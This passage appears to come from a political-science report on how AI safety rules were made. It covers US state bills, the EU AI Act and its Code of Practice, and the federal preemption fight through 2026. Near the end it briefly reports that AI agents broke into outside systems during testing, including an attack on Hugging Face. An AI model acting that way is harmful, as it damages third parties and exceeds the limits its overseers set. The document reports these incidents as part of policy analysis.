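| Compulsory audit, California SB 53 | Rejected | Late match | Match | Late match | Miss |
| Compulsory audit, New York | Rejected | — | Match | — | Miss |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models, New York | Rejected | Match | Match | Match | Miss |
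| Reports of dangers before harm occurs, New York | Rejected | Match | Match | Match | Miss |
| Coverage based on computing costs, New York | Rejected | Match | Match | Match | Miss |
| 72-hour reporting deadline, New York | Adopted | Miss | Miss | Miss | Match |
| Compulsory audit, Illinois | Adopted | Late match | Miss | Late match | Match |
| **Match rate, all positions** | | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
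| **Match rate without late matches** | | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Some of these entries required judgment. The developers' column combines companies that didn't always agree. In the last four New York rows, the companies' general request for a law like SB 53 counts as a request for California's version of each clause, and the trade groups' entries are based partly on a similar request from Tech:NYC. Without those four rows and the late matches, the developers' score would depend on the shutdown duty alone.

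Excluding late matches barely changes the developers' rate, but it changes what they seem to have achieved. Their four remaining matches are all provisions that failed, and the only adopted provision left in their column is one they didn't want. If the Illinois trade groups spoke for developers that stayed silent, the Illinois late match becomes a miss and the rate falls to 4 of 6, or 67 percent.

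The advocates' 25 percent understates their success because the table includes only ambitious demands that they or their allies made. They also wanted published safety frameworks, and counting those in all three states would raise their score to 5 of 11, or 45 percent.

Developers and governors have identical scores because they had the same position in every row where both had one, so the table can't show which of them decided. The history of the bills gives some evidence. Legislators passed SB 1047 over the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and passed the RAISE Act with its release ban despite the trade groups' letter. Both times, industry got the change it most wanted only after the governor intervened. New York's audit is an exception, since legislators removed it themselves.

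This counts against a simple version of the view that developers decide. The companies needed an official with a veto to agree with them, as we would expect if governments decide. The Illinois case doesn't clearly contradict either view, because no governor opposed its audit and the developers weren't united against it. It weakens the prediction that the least willing developer will prevail, but only if some of the companies that stayed silent opposed the audit.

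The coalition view fits the evidence less well. In 2024 OpenAI and TechNet both opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic was closer to the bill's supporters. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival Illinois bills, but by late May both had joined Secure AI in supporting SB 315, while TechNet objected to the bill's audit provision. These alliances changed too often to be a stable coalition, though the same people kept appearing.

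Funders' influence is harder to judge. Advocacy groups that rely on donors helped keep the audit on the agenda after it had failed twice. On the other side, the network supported by Andreessen Horowitz campaigned in New York and testified against the audit in Illinois. Its money may have mattered in New York, where its side won, but evidently wasn't enough in Illinois, where two leading developers and nearly every legislator supported the bill.

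Pluralism fits New York's final text best, because different groups won on fines, deadlines and the release ban. It also fits Illinois fairly well, because even the Republican minority there got changes to the audit. But industry and governors had the advantage in most of the bargaining shown in the table. They kept out most of the duties that would have restricted what developers could release, while advocates won a shorter deadline and a modest audit.

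### The kinds of states that legislate

Governors and companies matter only in states where someone introduces a bill. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, examined 385 AI-related bills from all 50 states. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to occur alongside an outcome instead of estimating the effect of each condition separately.

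States tended to introduce many bills if they combined a Democratic-leaning electorate with a relatively young population, or high income per person with a Democratic governor. Six states had both combinations: California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington. States with Republican-leaning electorates introduced fewer bills, as did states with older populations and either lower incomes or Republican governors. Denford and colleagues conclude that a state needs both money and political will to regulate AI.

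The study counts bills introduced on any AI subject, including deepfakes, so it gives little direct evidence of which safety measures pass. Only three of the six states that fit both patterns have a frontier AI law. Michigan is in one of the low-activity groups, but its pending bill would require outside evaluation. Wealth and party may make legislation more likely without determining how strict it is.

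Party also mattered less in the final votes on Illinois's SB 315 than the study's pattern might suggest, since no House member voted against it. Democrats may be more likely to introduce such legislation, but Republicans had little reason to oppose a modest bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported.

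## The European Union's rules as a second test

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta tried to shape the European Union's AI Act as well as the American state bills. If developers decide which safety measures are adopted, these companies should have won similar results in the EU and California. If governments decide, the results should depend more on which officials could block a measure and what they wanted.

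Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council of ministers from the 27 national governments each amend it, and both must approve the same text. Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. The Council can approve a law like the AI Act if at least 55 percent of governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote for it. Four governments can block such a law if they represent more than 35 percent of the population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them, so they need only one ally to block a law.

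### How general-purpose models got into the act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and placed no duties on general-purpose models. The Council's version, agreed in December 2022, extended some duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. ChatGPT had been released only a week earlier, so governments had taken up the issue before the public noticed it. In June 2023 Parliament went further and proposed duties for "foundation models" of every size.

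Within weeks, about 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* names three of the letter's initiators: René Obermann, chair of Airbus; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture capitalist; and Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was now an adviser to Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023.

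In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that covered general-purpose AI. In November the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. That would have left the duties Parliament had proposed for developers with little force.

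The compromise came in December 2023, after a 36-hour negotiation. According to CSIS, the act gives developers of the most capable models four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and to others that the Commission's AI Office designates. The act doesn't specify how to carry them out, and a developer may evaluate its own model.

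Whether developers won depends on what the final rules are compared with. Developers did well relative to Parliament's text, because the final rules cover fewer models and impose vaguer duties. They lost relative to the 2021 proposal, which contained no such duties, and relative to what France, Germany and Italy had asked for, because the duties are binding. A preference attainment score could support any of these conclusions, so it is more useful to ask why the three governments took the side they did.

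### Acting for domestic firms

France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which also wanted light rules. Both governments hoped these companies would make Europe less dependent on American technology. The companies may have influenced policy by persuading the governments to oppose Parliament's text, or the governments may have already wanted a national AI industry and chosen on their own to protect any company that might provide one. Either way, the company and the government would have asked for the same thing at the same time.

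There is some evidence that the governments needed little persuading. CSIS reports that member states' negotiators were reluctant from the outset to impose duties on frontier developers. If that reluctance goes back to the Council's first discussions in 2021, Mistral can't have caused it, because the company didn't exist yet. Italy took the same position as France and Germany without having a developer as prominent as theirs. But O's move from the French government to Mistral gave the company unusually good access, and general reluctance doesn't explain why the three governments intervened so late and so forcefully.

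Structural power may describe this better than either explanation alone. Officials wanted something only companies could supply, so they protected those companies without having to be threatened. But they couldn't be sure the companies would supply it. In February 2024, weeks after the member states approved the compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in Mistral.

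Comparing dated records of the governments' positions with the companies' requests would be the clearest way to separate the two explanations, but most of those records aren't public. PYMNTS reported a count of at least 565 meetings on the act between business interests and members of Parliament, but there was no equivalent count for the Council. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that corporate interests accounted for 66 percent of Parliament members' meetings on the act in 2023, and 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings. These figures are a poor guide to who won, because Parliament still wrote the strictest version and the most effective resistance came from the Council.

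### What scholars have measured

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyzes 505 responses that organizations in the EU gave the Commission in 2020, the year before it proposed the act. About 40 percent came from business. Respondents rated how worried they were about problems such as discrimination and danger to safety, and how important it was to have six kinds of mandatory requirement, including human oversight and record-keeping. The scores run from 1 to 5.

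| | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted weaker rules than everyone else did, but their score of 4.18 was still far from opposition. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries, which fits what France and Germany did three years later.

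The questions didn't cover frontier models, though, and only about a quarter of the business responses came from technology companies. Respondents could also call a requirement important without committing to anything, because nobody had drafted it yet. The study measures preferences, so it can't show whose preferences influenced the rules.

In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) tried to measure success, recording the positions of more than 1,000 organizations on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests when there was little conflict between groups or when Parliament's role was restricted.

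These laws long predate the AI Act, and the gap in technical knowledge between companies and officials is wider in AI than in most industries. But if the finding holds for AI, developers should have done better in the Code of Practice than in the act. Parliament had an equal say on the act but no vote on the Code, which filled in the details.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary and describes how a developer can meet its duties under the act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

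The participants didn't have equal access. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. Other participants submitted questions through an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. But Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

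Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the process, and complained to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms had recently won a Microsoft partner award. The consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments, which gave them some opportunity to favor a client, but the complaint doesn't show that they did.

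A better sign of influence is what happened to a clause on discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers must assess. Google and Microsoft asked for it to become optional, in identical wording, and the third draft made it optional. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcomed the removal of this two-level list from the final version. But the final text, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still treats only four risks as systemic in every case:

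- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Developers must consider discrimination when they look for other risks, but they decide whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had asked for.

The drafters also dropped numerical targets. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) suggested several, including one that 80 percent of a developer's evaluations of the most serious risks use state-of-the-art methods. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none. Targets like these might have led companies to run tests that were easy to count, but without them officials have less to check a developer's claims against.

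### The external evaluation clause

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft as calling for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The second draft mentioned external evaluators only "where appropriate".

WITNESS (2025), a human rights organization, said the third draft weakened the requirement for outside assessment, because companies could avoid it by pointing to their own expertise or to a similar model already considered safe. Industry groups still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

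The final version of the Code requires a developer to have independent outsiders evaluate its model, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is as safe as one already on the market or fully assessed, and its scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities can't be materially higher than the older model's. The second is for a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer can no longer skip outside evaluation because it has the expertise itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the final wording because companies could exempt themselves less easily than under the previous draft, but it thought the Code's safeguards as a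 whole were much weaker than in the first draft.

Torchio and Goodger think the first exception may rarely apply, because companies release new models to offer something the old ones lacked. A developer whose new model is clearly more capable than its last would normally need an outside evaluator. The second exception could matter more while qualified evaluators are scarce.

Dür and colleagues' prediction is only partly right. Developers weakened the Code's treatment of discrimination, but they didn't remove a duty that goes beyond the text of the act, even though Parliament had no vote.

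One reason may be that companies cared more about copyright. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was nothing compared with its resistance on copyright. The third draft weakened the copyright rules too, replacing a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information. Publishers and authors still got a copyright chapter, but Torchio and Goodger consider its language too narrow because it deals mainly with data that companies collect by crawling the web.

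### Who signed

Developers used their freedom to refuse to sign the Code as leverage. Meta said in February 2025, months before the final text, that it wouldn't sign. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that some officials came to measure the Code's success by whether American companies signed it, which allowed those companies to demand changes. Paul Nemitz knew the Commission well, having recently retired as a director there, but the article is an opinion piece. The American government also acted for its firms when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

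But the threat not to sign the Code had limits. The AI Act binds any company that sells a model in the EU, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission could also have made the Code generally valid without the companies' agreement, but it instead offered signatories a one-year grace period.

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code of practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* also lists Amazon. Meta did not sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes external evaluation, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, so at least one developer found the safety duties easier to accept than the others.

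### The Omnibus

The act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it postponed them to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

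In July 2025 executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for more than this, calling for a two-year pause that would also cover the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, and those duties began to apply on schedule in August. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and in November France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the Omnibus a day later, but a draft had already leaked, so the French and German request can't have been the original cause.

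The Commission had a practical reason to delay, because two European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Torchio and Goodger report that in spring 2025 officials had considered a pause only if problems with the standards arose. The Commission's politics had also changed. Birhane and colleagues note that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly advocated deregulation in October 2025. Late standards alone might have caused some delay, so the companies' letter probably affected the delay's length or timing more than whether it happened.

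The Omnibus left the general-purpose duties in place, so most of the relief went to businesses that sell or use AI in sensitive settings rather than to companies that train frontier models. Mistral asked for a pause for model developers but didn't get one, and it signed the Code a few weeks after asking.

### How the explanations fare in Europe

External evaluation is the hardest result to explain if developers decide which measures are adopted. The same companies faced similar proposals in California and Europe. California made outside evaluation optional, but in Europe OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed up to it. Their preferences can't explain that difference unless those preferences had changed. The European clause is in a voluntary code, so the developers did not lose outright, but a binding law backed the code and made it harder to refuse. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code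 of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reported that even after the changes, the trade association CCIA complained that the Code placed a "disproportionate burden" on developers.

The view that governments decide fits the evidence better, since national governments shaped the 2023 compromise and the Commission chose which duties to postpone. But the support for it is strongest where officials and domestic companies disagreed, as when the Commission refused to pause the rules for AI models. The evidence on the late-2023 resistance supports both views about equally.

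Funders may have helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda. In 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject unavoidable, the Future of Life Institute, a donor-funded nonprofit, was urging lawmakers to cover it in the rules. This is the sort of early preparation Kingdon described. But governments were free to ignore the advice, and by late 2023 three of them were trying to undo its results.

One alliance was fairly durable. Airbus and Mistral, or people close to them, pressed for lighter rules in 2023 and 2025, and the French government was sympathetic both times. The alliance looks more like a national industrial partnership than the coalition described earlier, because philanthropic funders had no evident part in it and the largest American developers weren't members.

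Pluralism best explains the contents of the Code. Safety researchers kept the requirement for external evaluation, publishers got a copyright chapter despite the developers' strongest objections, and developers got a shorter list of risks that they must address. Human rights groups did worst, although many took part. They lacked the technical knowledge that officials needed and, unlike developers, could not put pressure on officials by refusing to sign.

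## How stable the alliances are in the fight over federal preemption

Federal politicians have tried several times since May 2025 to override state AI laws, so the same companies, officials and advocacy groups have repeatedly had to take sides on nearly the same question. If a stable coalition governs AI safety policy, its members should have been on the same side each time.

### From a moratorium to a federal floor

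In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz had suggested the idea at a hearing that month, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "one federal framework, that is light touch" and called a patchwork of rules burdensome, according to Fortune (2025). The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in The New York Times as too blunt. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also opposed the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects more objections, including one from the national association of state legislatures.

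On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn failed. Senators who still wanted preemption had nothing to gain by voting to keep a ban that was going to be removed anyway.

By August OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

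Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. He couldn't repeal state laws himself, so he used the order to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and to threaten to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Governors Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, and Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, both objected.

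This indirect pressure may have influenced Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's broad 2024 AI law. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a lighter replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits were probably not his only reason.

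In February 2026 the administration also intervened against a Republican, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia. It wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill to have large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

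On March 20 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. CSIS describes them as a light-touch framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models and, in return, had licensed auditors check the largest developers every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Two software and technology trade groups, BSA and ITI, supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to its preemption clause (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers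 also wrote against the freeze.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety part of the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

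The bill was in several respects stricter on developers than the laws it would displace. Outside verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough, which Illinois's auditors don't do. Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though only with a written finding, a time limit and a right of appeal. Developers might welcome those limits, since no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds.

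On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced a different approach, "floor preemption", in which the federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. By late November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a floor vote in December.

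### Who changed sides

The table shows some of the most prominent participants at each step. CCIA is a technology trade group, and EPIC is a privacy and civil liberties organization.

| Step | Supported or accepted an override of state laws | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May–July 2025 | Trump administration, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, Sanders and 16 other Republican governors, Common Sense Media |
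| Defense bill and executive order, November–December 2025 | Trump administration, Andreessen Horowitz, CCIA | Sanders, DeSantis, Newsom, Common Sense Media, EPIC |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Trump administration, CCIA | EPIC |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan, BSA, ITI | Public Knowledge, Public Citizen, AFL-CIO, Fiefia |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan, Public Knowledge | Fiefia |
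| Floor preemption, November–December 2026 | CCIA, which wants one standard for all states | Trahan, EPIC |

OpenAI's entry reflects Altman's request for a single federal framework, not an endorsement of the full ten-year ban.

Ten participants appear in more than one row, and only Trahan and Public Knowledge changed columns. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft for locking states out of even light rules, then backed the July bill because the sponsors had narrowed the override, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI moved the same way. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he judged the June draft harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption, but he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*). Trahan moved in the opposite direction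 once her party no longer needed as many Republican votes.

The count of eight out of ten may overstate how stable the alliances are, because it overrepresents participants with fixed interests. Governors almost always want to keep their states' powers, and a national trade association almost always wants uniform rules. Anthropic, Google and Meta each appear only once, so the count would not show any later change in their positions.

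Some participants' arguments were also more flexible than their positions. At a panel on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption wasn't really an objective for its own sake and that the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. Fiefia said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act divides authority in a similar way, though Fiefia criticized the act and plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah.

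### OpenAI's path from licensing to light rules and back

OpenAI's position is easier to understand as two preferences, one about how strict the rules should be and one about which government should write them.

In May 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that frontier safety was a federal matter. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government, and two months later Altman asked for a "light touch". In spring 2026 OpenAI switched from backing a liability shield in Illinois to endorsing a compulsory audit there.

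On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", with testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that the company wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December and would support state legislation until then.

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is a fair headline compared with OpenAI's position in 2025. OpenAI had moved partway back to its 2023 position, supporting binding rules but not a license. Its preference for federal rules hardly changed in those three years. The bigger change was in its attitude to states legislating before Congress did, which it had wanted to stop in 2025.

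OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, and admitted that it had previously declined to support some of them. Newsom signed two of the four, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day, so OpenAI's public support came too late to help those two much. OpenAI also gave up little by supporting them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator, and that AB 1405's register of auditors becomes compulsory for the audits it covers only in 2029.

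### A weak national standard or a response to events?

Skeptics can argue that OpenAI wanted one weak national law to replace several stricter state laws. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to dislike legal uncertainty. OpenAI also didn't name a federal bill in its September post, according to Diario TI, although the FRONTIER Act had been before Congress for seven weeks and contained much of what OpenAI said it wanted. A company can ask for mandatory rules with little risk if it doesn't commit to any particular text.

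When OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026, it didn't need them to avoid strict ones. Congress had passed nothing and Trump preferred voluntary commitments, so OpenAI could have stayed quiet if it wanted only the lightest possible burden.

OpenAI said it had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. Its agents had also broken into outside systems during testing, which gave it reason both to change its mind and to want better publicity. But those incidents can't fully explain the shift, because OpenAI backed the Illinois audit in May, two months before its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, early enough to have influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI may also have concluded that Illinois would pass some kind of safety law anyway.

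OpenAI's response to floor preemption could help separate the two explanations. If it mainly wants a single cheap standard, it should oppose Trahan's new version, because the strictest state would still set the rules. If the events of 2026 persuaded it that stronger regulation was necessary, it should be more willing to accept a floor. This test is imperfect because a company can sincerely want strict rules and not want to follow several sets of them.

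### How state AI bills became partisan

Political parties could hold each side together even if its members disagree about AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this began in state legislatures. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced AI legislation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

The legislators agreed across party lines on general aims. About 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed more about methods. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans also thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies.

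The legislative histories show a similar pattern:

- In 2019 Idaho unanimously required public access to information about the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The sponsor had dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. One of the bill's main backers was a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened.
- Illinois required employers in 2019 to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, and both parties supported it. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making certain employers report applicants' race.
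- Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on party lines. Ten insurance associations opposed it or sought major changes, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.
- Colorado's 2022 limits on facial recognition won more Republican votes. Six academics gave evidence, all in favor of the bill.

Partisanship over the Colorado laws depended on whether a bill touched an existing dispute, such as racial discrimination, and on how much it required, rather than simply growing over time. Jacobson and her coauthors warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a modest law as the limit and Democrats accept it as a first step.

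Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. Trahan said in July that it would give developers a single standard "to build on", but by November she wanted states to be able to go further.

The study is a limited guide to frontier AI. Only about 2 percent of the invited legislators took part, and none were from California. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they miss bills that partisan conflict killed. They also end in 2022, before any state considered a bill like SB 1047. Preemption has since divided Republicans more than the study's pattern would suggest, as Fiefia's dispute with the White House shows.

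### Two sides, but many bargains

The fight over federal preemption doesn't fit the idea that a single coalition is in charge. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, which the administration wanted and other leading developers' lobbyists supported. Trump also couldn't get Congress to override state laws, even though his own party controlled it.

The opponents of federal preemption don't seem to form an advocacy coalition, although few participants in the fight changed sides and a belief about which level of government should have authority can count as a policy core belief in Sabatier's framework. There is little sign that DeSantis, Newsom, Anthropic and the AFL-CIO planned their opposition together, as members of such a coalition would, and they had separate reasons to dislike the proposal.

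The two sides also split when the question changes from who may regulate to what developers must do. Public Knowledge and several safety groups praised a Republican's bill that would have overridden state safety laws, because it offered strong audits in exchange. BSA and ITI supported a draft with audits every six months, while CCIA had objected to the Illinois audit bill. OpenAI sought a national standard but still endorsed state bills. Pluralists expect such shifting bargains, although the two sides stayed fairly steady on preemption itself.

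More such bargains are likely, because neither party can pass a preemption law alone. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

Jacobson and her coauthors cite research that describes coalitions in new policy fields as "embryonic", with members who may not yet have settled goals. The preemption fight has lasted only 19 months, while researchers using Sabatier's framework are expected to follow a coalition for a decade. The fight has also taken place entirely under one president and one Republican Congress, so the two sides have not yet faced a change of power in Washington.

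## Whether incidents and public attention change who wins

In the second half of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers, people inside the industry called for slower development, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. These events allow a rough test of another explanation, that no actor always wins and public attention decides who does. If this is right, developers should have started to lose fights they used to win.

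### What three theories expect

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject most voters ignore. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) concluded, "Business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much voters care about an issue. When voters don't care, companies can rely on their expertise and their access to officials, which Culpepper calls "quiet politics". Deferring to companies becomes riskier for politicians once voters are watching. But the public can follow only a few issues at a time, so in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) expects voters to restrain business on only a small number of them.

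Culpepper told Gultasli in the interview *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’* that about 200 proposed American food hygiene laws failed between 1880 and 1900. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* then exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry, and Congress passed food laws in 1906. Food producers stayed powerful but had to work within the new rules. Culpepper describes such scandals as "temporary punctuations within a broader equilibrium of business dominance".

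John Kingdon's theory gives more weight to preparation. As *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes it, three things develop separately: a problem that officials recognize, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood. A "policy window" opens when they come together. Later researchers divided the window into an agenda window, when officials take up a proposal, and a decision window, when vetoes and party numbers help determine whether they adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

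In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy can stay the same for years because a small set of groups often controls how people understand an issue and which institutions handle it. They argued that policy changes abruptly when outsiders redefine the issue or take it to a different institution. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner 2006) describes long stability with occasional large departures as the general pattern.

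Culpepper's theory predicts that after a serious AI incident, developers will lose on duties voters can easily understand, such as reporting the escape of an AI system, but keep winning on technical details such as auditors' methods. Kingdon's theory predicts that officials will adopt proposals drafted before the incident. Baumgartner and Jones would expect either continued stalemate or a change much larger than a slightly tougher audit, probably with a new committee or agency in charge. But their theory doesn't fit AI well, because the field is too young to have had a long period of stability.

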